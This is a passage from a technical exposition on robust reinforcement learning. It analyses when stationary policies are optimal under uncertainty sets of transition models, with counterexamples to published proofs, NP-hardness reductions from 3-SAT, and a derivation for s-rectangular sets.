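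where μ_min is the smallest start probability of any state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proved the property for policy tables, and Kitamura and colleagues restate it with this constant.

The proof compares two sums. Let A(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) be the saving from taking action a once in state s and then going back to π. If π* is optimal for P and d* is its visit frequency, then

J_P(π) − J_P(π*) = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a π*(a|s) A(s,a) / (1−γ),

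G_P(π) = Σ_s d(s) max_a A(s,a) / (1−γ).

In each state, the average saving in the first sum is at most the best saving in the second, which is never negative, so it remains only to compare the weights d*(s) and d(s). The frequency d*(s) is at most 1, and d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s) because the first time step alone contributes that much. The ratio d*(s)/d(s) is therefore at most D.

D is at least |S|/(1−γ), so with 100 states and γ = 0.9 it is at least 1,000. The excess cost can therefore be sizeable when the gradient is small, but not when it is zero. The argument works because all the savings are computed under one model. An action that lowers cost in some state does so however often the agent visits that state, so changing the weights never turns a saving into a loss. With several models, the same action can lower cost under one and raise it under another.

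### Subgradient dominance for the worst case

The worst-case version replaces the gradient with the most favourable subgradient:

Φ(π) − min Φ ≤ D · min over g in ∂Φ(π) of max over π′ in Π of g·(π − π′).

The minimum over g is there because a policy counts as stationary if even one subgradient predicts no improvement. If this inequality holds for some finite D, every stationary policy is optimal. Kitamura and colleagues show that the excess cost is then also at most D′ times the length of the Moreau envelope's gradient, where

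D′ = 2D√|S| + (1−γ)/(4√|A|).

The first term bounds the suboptimality of the proximal point, and the second accounts for the distance between that point and π. The update counts given earlier for reaching a near-optimal policy rely on this bound.

Part of the step from one model to many is easy. Let P be any worst-case model at π. The adversary can always choose P, so min Φ is at least min J_P, and

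Φ(π) − min Φ ≤ J_P(π) − min J_P ≤ D · G_P(π).

A policy that is stationary for one of its worst-case models is therefore optimal for the robust problem. But by Danskin's theorem, stationarity for Φ requires only that some weighted average of the worst-case gradients give no first-order improvement in any feasible direction. A proof of subgradient dominance has to derive a condition on a single model from this condition on the average, or use an argument that doesn't need a single-model condition.

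### The claims

The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues claimed to have done this for every compact uncertainty set. Its central theorem bounds any policy's excess cost by a constant times the norm of the envelope's gradient. From this, it concludes that DRPG, the double-loop method, comes within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates, even for non-rectangular sets, provided that the inner loop is accurate enough. The 2024 follow-up by Wang and colleagues claimed a rate of 1/ε for its mirror-descent method on general sets, for both policy tables and softmax policies, and a rate of log(1/ε) for policy tables on s-rectangular sets.

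Li and colleagues combined a similar inequality with their Langevin solver for the worst-case model. They presented the result as the first complete method with a global guarantee for non-rectangular sets.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) added constraints to the problem in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Their agent must minimise one worst-case cost f(π) while keeping others below given limits. The usual approach is to minimise f(π) plus a multiplier times the constraint violation h(π). They showed that gradient descent on this sum can get stuck even with only two models, because the objective and the constraint can have different worst-case models whose gradients cancel. In their example, the sum at the point where descent gets stuck is at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)) above its minimum, or about 1.69 at γ = 0.9.

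They proposed guessing a target y for the objective and minimising max(f(π) − y, h(π)). If the minimum is at most zero, some policy meets both the target and the constraints, and a bisection search finds the lowest such y. They argued that a maximum avoids the cancellation because each update follows the gradient of either the objective or the constraint, never their sum. But where the two terms are equal, the subgradients of the maximum include every weighted average of the two gradients, so the gradients can still cancel and make a policy stationary.

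None of these claims seemed to contradict the known hardness of robust problems, because the classic NP-hardness result concerns finding the worst-case model, and the papers assumed a solver for that. Experiments were also unlikely to expose an error, because Wang and colleagues compared DRPG with a known optimum only on rectangular sets.

### A bad local minimum with three states

The counterexample has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a costly state s₊. The agent pays 1 each time it leaves s₊ and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1. All transitions are deterministic:

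| State | Action | Next state under P₁ | Next state under P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₁ | a₂ | s₊ | s₁ |
| s₂ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | s₂ | s₊ |
| s₊ | either | s₂ | s₁ |

The second model is the first with s₁ and s₂ swapped.

An agent that always plays a₁ never enters s₊, so it incurs a cost only if it starts there. Its cost is 0.1 under both models, and no policy can do better. An agent that always plays a₂ never enters s₊ from one of the ordinary states, but from the other it passes through s₊ once before reaching that safe state. This adds 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 to its cost under either model, for a total of 0.505.

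Let x be the probability of a₁ in s₁ and y the probability of a₁ in s₂. (The choice in s₊ has no effect.) Solving the Bellman equations gives

J_{P₁}(x, y) = 0.1 + (1−x)(0.0405 + 0.8019y) / (0.1 − 0.09x + 0.171y − 0.081xy),

and J_{P₂}(x, y) is the same expression with x and y exchanged. At the policy that always plays a₂, where x = y = 0, the two models tie and the slopes are:

| | Slope in x | Slope in y |
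|---|---|---|
| Under P₁ | −0.04 | +7.33 |
| Under P₂ | +7.33 | −0.04 |
| Average | +3.64 | +3.64 |

Under P₁, playing a₁ in s₁ keeps the agent there and delays the cost by one step, which reduces the discounted cost by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 per use. The discounted number of visits to s₁ is only 0.45, so the slope is −0.0405. Under P₂, s₁ is the safe state, and the discounted number of visits is about 9. Playing a₁ there moves the agent to s₂, from which a₂ leads to s₊, at a discounted cost of 0.81 per use. Changing the policy in s₁ therefore loses about 180 times as much under P₂ as it gains under P₁.

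No combination of small changes lowers Φ either, because the larger of the two costs is at least their average, and the average rises by about 3.64 for each unit of probability moved to a₁ in either state. The policy is therefore a strict local minimum of Φ. It is stationary, since any weighted average of the costs that gives each model at least 0.6% of the weight has no negative slope. Its excess cost is 0.405, so subgradient dominance would require 0.405 ≤ D × 0, which is false for every D.

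Gradient dominance still holds for each model separately. Under P₁ alone, the predicted improvement is 0.0405, so with D = 100 the bound on the excess cost is 4.05, well above the true value of 0.405. The predicted improvement disappears only when we average across the models.

Small subgradient steps cannot move far from this policy. With η = 0.1, if the solver first returns P₁, the first step raises x to 0.002 and would lower y, but the projection keeps y at zero. With x positive and y zero, P₂ is the worst-case model. The next step raises y to 0.002 and would lower x by about 0.36, but the projection stops x at zero. P₁ is then the worst case, and the following step returns to the previous policy, so the run alternates between these two policies forever. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for every small enough step size, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting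 value, whichever subgradients the method uses.

Larger steps do not reliably help. With η = 1 the same alternation continues, and x and y stay below 0.05. Steps of 10 or more, constant or growing, leave the neighbourhood, but the run then keeps jumping between x = 0, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 0. At both policies the worst-case model cycles the agent through all three states, and the worst-case return is 3.21.

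The two pure policies are separated by mixed ones that do badly under both models because they keep leaving the safe state. Along the line x = y, the worst-case return rises from 0.505 to a peak of 1.94 at about x = 0.47, then falls to 0.1. With small steps, a run that starts on this line reaches the optimum if its initial x is above the peak's and ends at the bad policy if it is below. The common choice of starting with equal action probabilities, x = y = ½, is only slightly above the peak, but it succeeds here.

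### The sign error in the 2023 proof

The proof by Wang and colleagues begins correctly. At the proximal point π̃, it bounds the excess cost by a constant times a weighted average of the terms

(π̄ₖ − π̃)·(−∇J_{Pₖ}(π̃)),

where Pₖ is a worst-case model and π̄ₖ is the policy that looks best under its gradient. Each π̄ₖ may be different, which prevents the average from collapsing into a single subgradient. To remove them, the proof replaces every entry of π̄ₖ − π̃ with the largest one. All the terms then contain the same constant vector, and the gradients combine as required.

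The gradient entries are never negative, so the second factor has no positive entries. Replacing the vector with a larger one therefore makes the product smaller, but the proof treats the product as larger.

In the three-state example, the bad policy is its own proximal point. The best-looking policy under P₁ changes s₁ from a₂ to a₁, with a predicted improvement of 0.0405. The largest entry of the change is 1 and the gradient entries under P₁ sum to 9.1, so this step of the proof requires 0.0405 to be at most −9.1. As Kitamura and colleagues note, the chain of inequalities bounds a nonnegative excess cost above by a quantity that is never positive. This is possible only if the proximal point is already optimal, which is what the proof was meant to show.

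### The convex-hull error and the erratum

The 2024 proof by Kitamura and colleagues took a different route and failed at the step from single models to averages. It correctly shows that the excess cost is at most D times the smallest G_P(π) among the worst-case models. It then claims that this minimum stays the same when taken over all weighted averages of the gradients, which would give subgradient dominance.

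The justification for the claimed equality was Sion's minimax theorem, which allows exchanging a minimum and a maximum under certain convexity conditions. The set of policies is convex, but the set of worst-case gradients generally isn't. The equality fails even in a one-dimensional example. Let y be −1 or 1, and let x range over the interval from −1 to 1. For either y, the largest value of xy is 1, so the minimum over y is 1. If y may also be an average of −1 and 1, it can be 0, and the minimum drops to 0. In the three-state problem, the corresponding values are 0.0405 for each model separately and 0 when averages are allowed.

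In an erratum on the first page of their 2024 paper, Kitamura and colleagues give this counterexample, withdraw the claim that stationary points are optimal, and state that their main result, the guarantee for constrained problems, is incorrect. The paper's finding about traps in the multiplier approach doesn't depend on the faulty equation.

### The argument for non-rectangular sets

Kitamura and colleagues count the setting of Li and colleagues among those that researchers had wrongly believed to be subgradient-dominant, but they do not analyse Li and colleagues' proof. The key lemma in that proof bounds the excess cost by (C√(2|S|) + L/(2ℓ)) times the norm of the envelope's gradient, where C is the largest ratio between two policies' visit frequencies in any state. The lemma assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other under every policy and every model.

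The proof starts from a policy where the envelope's gradient has length ε and infers that some subgradient at the proximal point has length at most ε. This inference holds without constraints, but policy tables are constrained, so a small envelope gradient only limits how fast the cost can fall along moves that keep the table a valid policy. At the optimum of the two-button problem, for example, the envelope's gradient is zero, but the shortest subgradient has length 2.34.

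The proof next assumes that the gradient for some single worst-case model has length at most ε, although Danskin's theorem gives this bound only for an average of such gradients. This gap alone would be easy to fix, because the gradients are nonnegative and cannot cancel, so at least one is no more than √(|S||A|) times as long as the average. Cancellation occurs only in the slopes along valid moves, which the first step ignored.

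The lemma's conclusion also fails for some of the sets it covers. The original three-state example violates two of the lemma's assumptions. Some of its states are unreachable from others, and its set contains only two models, while the lemma requires parameters that fill a region with an interior. Adding a single start state that leads to the other three with the original start probabilities, and giving every transition a small chance of ending in any state, makes every state reachable. Replacing each of the two models with a small region of similar models, while keeping the symmetry between them, gives the parameter set an interior. If these changes are small enough, the slopes barely move and a bad local minimum remains.

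The resulting set consists of two separate pieces, so it isn't convex. The solvers that Li and colleagues propose for the worst-case model require convex sets. Their global guarantee lacks a valid proof for convex non-rectangular sets, but this example does not show that it is false.

### Near-optimal policies can be NP-hard to find

One might hope that a cleverer method could escape such traps. Kitamura and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do so in general unless P = NP. For any fixed discount factor γ, finding a policy within ε of the optimum is NP-hard for finite sets of transition models whenever

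ε < γ³ / (2(1−γ)).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 3.645 and the highest possible cost is 10, so even a rough approximation can be hard to find.

The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into a robust decision process. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "u or not v or w", each with three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. The translation uses one model per clause:

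1. From the start state, the model for a clause leads to a state that represents that clause.
2. There, the agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to a state that represents it.
3. In the variable's state, the agent chooses "true" or "false". If the choice makes the clause true, the agent moves to a state where it never pays. Otherwise it moves to a trap that costs 1 per step for ever.

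A variable that appears in several clauses has only one state. A memoryless policy must treat the variable the same way in every clause, so the policy's choices define a single assignment for the whole formula. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the policy that follows it has a worst-case return of zero.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, every policy does badly, even a randomised one. Any policy defines an assignment in which a variable is true if the policy chooses "true" for it with probability above one half, and false otherwise. Some clause is false under this assignment. Under that clause's model, whichever variable the agent picks, it makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half. The agent enters the trap at the third step, so the trap's total cost is γ³/(1−γ), and the worst-case return is at least half of that. The bound is exact for the formula with three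 variables and all eight possible clauses on them, because tossing a fair coin for every variable attains it, giving 3.645 at γ = 0.9.

The optimal worst-case return is therefore either zero or at least 3.645. If a policy is within ε of the optimum for some ε < 3.645, computing its worst-case return shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

The list of models here is finite, so the exact worst-case return and a subgradient are easy to compute, and each update of projected subgradient descent takes polynomial time. If a polynomial number of updates always led to a near-optimal policy, the method would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. A subgradient describes how the cost changes near the current assignment, but it does not show which distant assignment, if any, satisfies all the clauses. Earlier hardness results did not rule out the claims of 2023 to 2025, because those results concerned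 evaluating a policy, finding the best deterministic policy or finding an exact optimum.

The construction starts every run in one state, whereas the dominance claims require a start distribution that covers all states. Kitamura and colleagues meet this requirement by mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into the start distribution, and the problem stays hard for a smaller ε. Therefore, even where subgradient dominance holds with some finite constant, that constant cannot always be polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP.

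The number of models grows with the number of clauses, so the theorem doesn't show that problems with two or three models are hard. The theorem also depends on the restriction to memoryless policies. An agent that could remember which clause it had passed through could choose the right value for that clause alone, at a cost of zero.

The second hardness result concerns transition sets that are finite and sa-rectangular, combined with a finite list of cost functions. Finding a policy within ε of the optimum is NP-hard if

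ε < γ² / (2(2−γ)),

which is 0.368 at γ = 0.9. Here the adversary can freely choose which clause state follows the start, and the list has one cost function per clause. The difficulty is to make the adversary pick the clause that matches the cost function. The m-th function does this by charging at least 1/(2−γ) per step from the m-th clause state onwards, even for correct choices. At γ = 0.9 the total from there is at least 9.09, while every other clause state leads to at most 9, so the matching clause is always the worst. The optimal worst-case return is then 8.18 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 8.55 if it isn't.

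The same construction applies to robust problems with constraints. If each cost function must stay at or below 8.18, a valid policy exists only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is therefore NP-hard, even without an objective to minimise.

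## Uncertainty sets for which every stationary policy is optimal

A user can often tell from the form of an uncertainty set whether every stationary policy is optimal. The answer depends on which states the process can start in, whether the adversary controls costs or transitions, and whether the adversary's choices in different states are linked.

### Every state needs a positive start probability

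Even under a single model, a stationary policy can be suboptimal if the starting distribution doesn't cover every state. Suppose every run starts in state A, where the agent can stay at a cost of 0.5 per step or move to B for free. The agent can't leave B, and at each step there it picks an action that costs 1 or a free one. Consider the policy that stays in A and would pick the costly action in B. At γ = 0.9 its total cost is 5. Moving to B would raise the cost to 9, so no small change to the policy in A helps. The gradient in B is zero because the agent never goes there. The policy is therefore stationary, although moving to B and picking the free action would reduce the cost to 0.

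If B has a start probability of 0.01, the discounted count of visits to B is 0.1. Gradient steps then shift probability towards the free action at B and, once the expected cost from B is low enough, towards moving as well. In general, d(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s), so if every state has a positive start probability, every state has positive weight in the gradient.

A user whose process always starts in one state can mix a little of the uniform distribution into μ. With weight w on the uniform part, the optimal policy for the modified problem is within w/((1−w)(1−γ)) of optimal in the original one, or 0.101 for w = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. However, the dominance constant D = 1/((1−γ)μ_min) can then be as large as |S|/(w(1−γ)), which is 100,000 for 100 states. For s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that a single memoryless policy is best among memoryless policies from every start distribution, so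 a policy that is optimal for the mixed distribution, which covers every state, is also optimal for the original one.

From here on, every state has a positive start probability.

### One worst-case transition model

A proof that stationary policies are optimal has to get from a weighted average of worst-case gradients to a single model.

Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions under which this is possible. One is that each policy has only one worst-case transition model, though several cost functions may tie for worst. This model may differ from policy to policy.

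Let P be the worst-case transition model at π, let c₁, …, c_k be tied cost functions, and let g be the average of their gradients with weights αᵢ. Under fixed transitions the expected cost is linear in the cost function, so g is exactly the gradient for the averaged cost function c̄ = Σ αᵢcᵢ. Single-model dominance then gives

J_{c̄,P}(π) − J_{c̄,P}(π*) ≤ D · max over π′ of g·(π − π′),

where π* is an optimal robust policy. Every tied model costs Φ(π) at π and at most Φ(π*) at π*, so the left side is at least the robust excess cost. This is subgradient dominance with the same constant as for one model. Kitamura and colleagues reach the same inequality by comparing visit frequencies state by state.

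When only the costs are uncertain, the condition holds for any compact set of cost functions, even one with only a few functions. For example, suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, and either the first or the second costs 1 while the other costs 0. If the policy chooses each action with equal probability, its expected cost is the same under both cost functions, although a different action is better under each. Its worst-case return is ½, the best possible.

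It also holds for problems with one known model and an objective that is convex in the visit frequencies d(s,a), the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs. Kitamura and colleagues show that these are the same problems in another form. To see how, suppose the agent should spread its visits evenly and minimises the sum of the squared state frequencies. For any other frequencies e,

Σ_s d(s)² ≥ Σ_s d(s) [2e(s) − Σ_{s′} e(s′)²],

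with equality at e = d. The bracket is a cost function, so the objective is a maximum over cost functions. If the agent spends 70% of its time in one state and 30% in another, the worst of them charges 0.82 in the first state and 0.02 in the second, for an average of 0.58, which equals 0.7² + 0.3². Imitation learning, exploration and constrained problems with known transitions fit the same form. Earlier work had already established dominance for such objectives from this hidden convexity.

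Cost-only problems also have an alternative to policy gradients. The possible visit frequencies satisfy

Σ_a d(s′,a) = (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a),

which is linear in d. Minimising the largest of several linear costs subject to these equations is a linear program, and π(a|s) = d(s,a)/Σ_{a′} d(s,a′) recovers the policy.

Penalised adversaries also meet the condition if the penalty makes the worst-case model unique, as the Kullback–Leibler and strong quadratic penalties described earlier do. We can include the penalty in the cost function, so that a penalised model is an ordinary model with lower costs. Every stationary policy is then optimal for the penalised objective, though not necessarily for Φ.

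Kitamura and colleagues leave open which broader classes of non-rectangular sets have a unique worst case without a penalty.

### One largest action-value function

The other condition allows several worst-case transition models. It requires that, at every policy, one of them, labelled model 1, has action values satisfying Q₁(s,a) ≥ Qᵢ(s,a) for every state s, action a and tied model i. Let Aᵢ(s,a) = Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s,a) be the amount by which taking action a once lowers the value under model i.

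1. All tied models have the same state values. Averaging the inequality over the policy's actions gives Vᵢ(s) ≤ V₁(s). The start distribution gives both value functions the same average, because the models tie. Every state has positive weight in that average, so the values must agree everywhere.

2. Every action therefore saves at least as much under the other tied models as under model 1: Aᵢ(s,a) ≥ A₁(s,a).

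3. The excess cost of π is at most its excess cost under model 1, which is at most Σ_s max_a A₁(s,a)/(1−γ), since visit frequencies never exceed 1.

4. For a subgradient with weights αᵢ, the largest predicted improvement is Σ_s max_a Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ(s)Aᵢ(s,a)/(1−γ). By step 2 and the bound dᵢ(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s), this is at least Σ_s μ(s) max_a A₁(s,a).

Comparing the last two bounds gives subgradient dominance, again with D = 1/((1−γ)μ_min). The agent may visit different states under the tied models, so their gradients can differ greatly. But an action that lowers the cost under model 1 lowers it under all of them, so the gradients cannot cancel.

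For sa-rectangular sets, the condition follows from the robust Bellman equation. All worst-case models share the same values V, and the largest possible action value is

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ · max over P(·|s,a) in 𝒫_{s,a} of Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′).

The adversary can attain all these maxima at once because it chooses separately for each state and action. Tied models can have different action values only for actions that the policy never takes, since a lower Q for any action it does take would lower V. In the earlier example with rooms A and B, the agent goes to different rooms under the tied models, but each action has the same cost under all of them.

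Kitamura and colleagues extend the argument to r-rectangular sets, in which every transition is a mixture of r unknown distributions wᵢ with known weights φᵢ(s,a). The action values of a worst-case model are

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) Σ_{s′} wᵢ(s′)V(s′).

The adversary can choose each wᵢ to maximise the corresponding inner sum. Because the weights φᵢ are nonnegative, these choices maximise the action values for all states and actions simultaneously. Earlier global guarantees for first-order methods covered sa-rectangular sets, including contamination sets, but dominance for r-rectangular sets was new.

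Neither condition implies the other. The two-action cost example has no largest action-value function at the tie. Conversely, if all costs are zero, every transition model is a worst case, but all action values are equal.

The local minimum in the three-state counterexample violates both conditions. State s₁ has value 0.9 under one of the tied models and 0 under the other, and these values are swapped for s₂. This suggests a quick test for problems with fixed costs. If two tied transition models have different state values at some policy, the set cannot be sa-, s- or r-rectangular.

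### The rate, and what it is worth

Dominance turns the bound on the Moreau envelope's gradient into a bound on the excess cost. With η = 1/√T, Kitamura and colleagues obtain an excess cost of at most ε after a number of updates of order

|A|⁴|S|² / ( ε⁴ μ_min⁴ (1−γ)¹⁸ ).

Fourteen of the eighteen powers of 1/(1−γ) come from the descent bound and four from the dominance constant. Halving 1−γ multiplies the count by about 262,000. Because μ_min is at most 1/|S|, it also raises the effective power of |S| from two to six.

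For three equally likely start states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the dominance constant D is 30, and the constant D′ that multiplies the envelope's gradient is 104. Guaranteeing an excess cost of at most 0.1 then takes 3 × 10²⁸ updates. With the tuned step size from earlier, the power of 1/(1−γ) in the bound on the number of updates falls from 18 to 12, and the number of updates falls to 1.5 × 10²². With the sharper argument that gave a rate of 1/ε³, the power is 11 and the number of updates is 3 × 10²⁰. For a convex s-rectangular set of the same size, robust value iteration needs 72 sweeps to guarantee the same accuracy, by Grand-Clément's error bound.

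The theorem is therefore useful mainly because it rules out bad stationary policies. Its bound applies to the lowest worst-case return among the iterates, so it also justifies keeping the policy with the lowest recorded Φ when the worst-case solver is exact. With an inexact solver, an inner error of δ can add up to about 12,500√δ to the guaranteed excess cost in this example, so keeping that addition below 0.1 requires δ below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

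### Sets that are rectangular by state only

The two-button problem is s-rectangular and satisfies neither condition. In the version with a permanently costly trap, the two models have equal cost at x = ½. In each model, pressing the bad button has cost 9 and pressing the harmless one has cost 7.36, but the bad button is different in the two models. Kitamura and colleagues verify directly that the problem is subgradient-dominant with D = 1. They list the general s-rectangular case as an open problem and conjecture that dominance holds.

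The argument below proves the conjecture when costs are fixed. It is a derivation rather than a published theorem, so anyone who relies on it should check the steps. It uses a fact about policy evaluation that Grand-Clément explains by treating the adversary as the decision-maker in a separate decision process. In each state s, the adversary's action is to choose transitions P_s from 𝒫_s. As in any ordinary decision process, the adversary has a single choice of transitions across all states that is best from every start state.

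Assume that 𝒫 is compact, convex and s-rectangular, fix a policy π, and let V be its worst-case value function.

1. The worst-case models form a convex product set. Because every state has positive start probability, a model is a worst case exactly when its value function is V. This happens exactly when, in every state, P_s maximises

Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P_s(s′|a)V(s′) ].

This expression is linear in P_s, so its maximisers form a convex set 𝒲_s. The set of all worst-case models is the product of these sets over the states.

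2. Any average of worst-case gradients matches one worst-case model, up to a positive factor in each state. Take worst-case models Pᵢ with weights αᵢ and let w(s) = Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ(s). Define

P̄(·|s,a) = Σᵢ αᵢdᵢ(s)Pᵢ(·|s,a) / w(s).

In each state, P̄ is a mixture of members of 𝒲_s with the same weights for every action. It therefore belongs to 𝒲_s, and P̄ as a whole is a worst-case model. All the models share the value function V, so the averaged gradient is

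g(s,a) = w(s)Q̄(s,a)/(1−γ),

where Q̄ is the action-value function under P̄.

3. A stationary policy is optimal for P̄. Stationarity means that, for some such g, the policy uses only actions with the smallest g(s,a) in each state. Since w(s) is positive, these are the actions with the smallest Q̄(s,a). A policy that already uses only the best actions under its own action values is optimal for that model.

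4. It is therefore optimal for the robust problem. For any other policy π′,

Φ(π) = J_P̄(π) ≤ J_P̄(π′) ≤ Φ(π′).

The pair (π, P̄) is a saddle point: neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its choice alone.

The mixing proportions in step 2 usually differ between states. Suppose two models have equal weight in the average, and their discounted visit counts are 6 and 2 in one state and 1 and 3 in another. Then P̄ mixes their transitions ¾ to ¼ in the first state and ¼ to ¾ in the second. An s-rectangular set contains this combination, but a set that links the transitions in the two states may not. In the three-state counterexample, the argument fails earlier, at step 1, because the tied models have different value functions.

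The quantitative version follows from the same construction. Let Ā(s,a) = V(s) − Q̄(s,a). The excess cost is at most Σ_s max_a Ā(s,a)/(1−γ), and the improvement that g predicts is Σ_s w(s) max_a Ā(s,a)/(1−γ). Since w(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s),

Φ(π) − min Φ ≤ D · max over π′ of g·(π − π′), with D = 1/((1−γ)μ_min).

This holds for every subgradient g, including the one with the smallest predicted improvement. The constant is again the same as for a single model.

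Dominance doesn't require convexity. Grand-Clément notes that replacing each 𝒫_s by its convex hull leaves every memoryless policy's worst-case return unchanged, because the adversary maximises a linear function in each state. Models that attain the worst case in the original set also attain it in the larger one, so every subgradient for the original set is also a subgradient for the larger one. The inequality therefore holds for the original set too, which gives dominance for every compact s-rectangular set of transition models. Dominance also holds if the adversary chooses costs and transitions together in each state, independently of other states, because the expression in step 1 is linear in both.

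Grand-Clément has two proofs that a saddle point exists for convex s-rectangular sets, one of them using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Our derivation is a third proof. Φ has a minimum because Π is compact, the minimiser is stationary, and step 4 then gives the adversary's half of the saddle point.

The mixed model P̄ can also show that a policy is optimal, because the optimal cost under any one model is a lower bound on min Φ. At x = ½ in the original button problem, model 1 gives only the trivial bound of 0, because an agent that knows the model can avoid the costly button. The equal mixture makes both buttons equally bad and gives a bound of 0.909, which equals the policy's worst-case return, so the policy is optimal.

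### The same structure in two-player games

A zero-sum stochastic game has a similar structure. In every state, a minimising and a maximising player choose actions simultaneously, and the pair of actions determines the cost and the distribution of the next state. If the adversary has finitely many choices in each state under an s-rectangular set, those choices are the maximising player's actions, and randomising over them gives their convex hull.

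Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, study players who run policy gradient on sampled trajectories and see only their own actions. They prove that, against a fixed opponent, either player's nearly stationary policy is nearly a best response. In their main theorem, they prove that the minimising player's policies have an average excess worst-case cost of at most ε after on the order of 1/ε^12.5 episodes. The minimising player must take much smaller steps than the opponent, of order ε^10.5 rather than ε⁶, so that the opponent stays close to a best response.

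In their proof outline, Daskalakis and colleagues use the minimising player's gradient dominance to get from a small envelope gradient to a nearly optimal policy. This step needs more than dominance against each fixed opponent, which also holds for each model in the three-state counterexample. A complete argument must also rule out cancellation between the gradients for different best responses. The derivation above does this for games whose start distribution covers every state, because the opponent's best responses form a convex product set.

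### Earlier guarantees that this supports

The derivation restores the global guarantee for s-rectangular sets of DRPG, the double-loop method of Wang, Ho and Petrik. The bound is still of order 1/ε⁴ policy updates, but its constant came from the step with the sign error, so the iteration counts need to be recomputed with D′. The result is also consistent with DRPG's success on s-rectangular Garnet problems.

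The bound for Lin and colleagues' single-loop method also holds again, with the same correction to the constants, so the method reaches an excess cost of ε in O(1/ε⁴) rounds.

This section does not strengthen the case for the faster rates discussed earlier. The mirror-descent claim of Wang, Xu and colleagues still fails on the buttons problem, which is s-rectangular, and the 1/ε rate of Kumar and colleagues still requires a smooth objective.

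The argument also doesn't help with robust constraints, because having several cost functions couples the states even when the transition set is sa-rectangular.

### A related result in control

In H∞ control, a controller K uses measurements of a linear system to set its input while an unknown disturbance acts on the system. The worst-case objective J(K) is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance. Like Φ, it is neither smooth nor convex. Tang and Zheng proved in 2023 that, under a technical condition, exactly stationary controllers are optimal. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026) shows that nearly stationary controllers are nearly optimal.

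The proof changes coordinates. A certificate is a set of matrices which proves that a controller's amplification is at most some number. In suitable coordinates, the certificates form a convex set and the certified number is one of the coordinates. Start at a certificate that is exact for K and move in a straight line towards an exact certificate for a better controller K*. The certified number falls at the constant rate J(K) − J(K*). Translated back, the initial movement is a direction v for the controller, along which J must fall at least as fast. If the shortest subgradient at K has length r, J can fall at a rate of at most r‖v‖, so

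J(K) − J(K*) ≤ r‖v‖.

On a compact region of exact certificates, ‖v‖ is at most a constant, which gives the linear relation between stationarity and excess cost.

The theorem is less useful in practice near corners, because the shortest subgradient there can stay long, as it does for Φ. Soleymani and Jaillet instead use Goldstein stationarity, which looks for a short average of subgradients taken at points within a distance δ. They report that an existing method finds such a controller using on the order of 1/(δr³) evaluations, up to logarithms, where r is now the target length of the average. The cost bound then has an extra term for how much the subgradients change within the distance δ. In the button problem at x = 0.51, with δ = 0.02, that change is 0.65, about twice the slope. They also say that their general bound does not show that a particular algorithm will stay in the compact region.

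When the system model is known, a convex method avoids these problems. Soleymani and Jaillet describe a bisection that tests whether a certificate exists for a given amplification. It needs on the order of log(1/ε) tests. The theorem concerns linear systems with disturbances, so it does not directly apply to uncertain transition tables.

### Applying the check

If a set fails the check, one option is to enlarge it until it is s-rectangular, which works well on the three-state counterexample. When the adversary can choose between the two models separately in each state, the policy that always plays a₁ still never enters the costly state s₊ from s₁ or s₂, so its worst-case return remains 0.1. The policy that always plays a₂ now re-enters s₊ every second step and costs 4.79, up from 0.505. In s₁ the worst-case model assigns a cost of 4.26 to a₁ and 4.74 to a₂, so the gradient leads away from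 the old trap. In other problems the extra pessimism can move the optimum, so the user should re-evaluate the resulting policy on the original set.

Another option is to restart descent from several policies and keep the best result. The single-model optima bound how much that result could still improve. In the counterexample, the optimum under P₁ alone is 0.1, so a run that ends at 0.1 has succeeded. The bound can be looser. In the earlier 3-SAT example with all eight clauses on three variables, each single-model optimum is zero because an agent that knows the clause can always satisfy it, but the best robust return is 3.645.

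The table assumes that every state has a positive start probability, the sets are compact, and costs do not depend on the next state.

| Uncertainty set | Is the worst case computable? | Are all stationary policies optimal? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only, any shape | Yes, for a short list or a set over which linear functions are easy to maximise | Yes | Use descent, or a convex program over visit frequencies |
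| sa-rectangular transitions | Yes, by robust policy evaluation | Yes | Use dynamic programming if the table is small enough, otherwise descent |
| r-rectangular transitions | Yes, by dynamic programming | Yes | As for sa-rectangular sets |
| s-rectangular transitions | Yes, if the problem in each state is tractable | Yes, by the derivation above | As for sa-rectangular sets; expect randomised policies |
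| Penalised adversary with a unique worst case | Yes, for the Kullback–Leibler penalty or a strong enough quadratic one on a tractable convex set | Yes, for the penalised objective | Re-evaluate the final policy without the penalty |
| Short list of transition models that links states | Yes, one linear system per model | Not in general | Restart descent, penalise the adversary, or enlarge the set to a rectangular one |
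| sa-rectangular transitions with a linked list of cost functions | Yes, one robust evaluation per cost function | Not in general | Restart descent, or let the adversary choose costs separately in each state |
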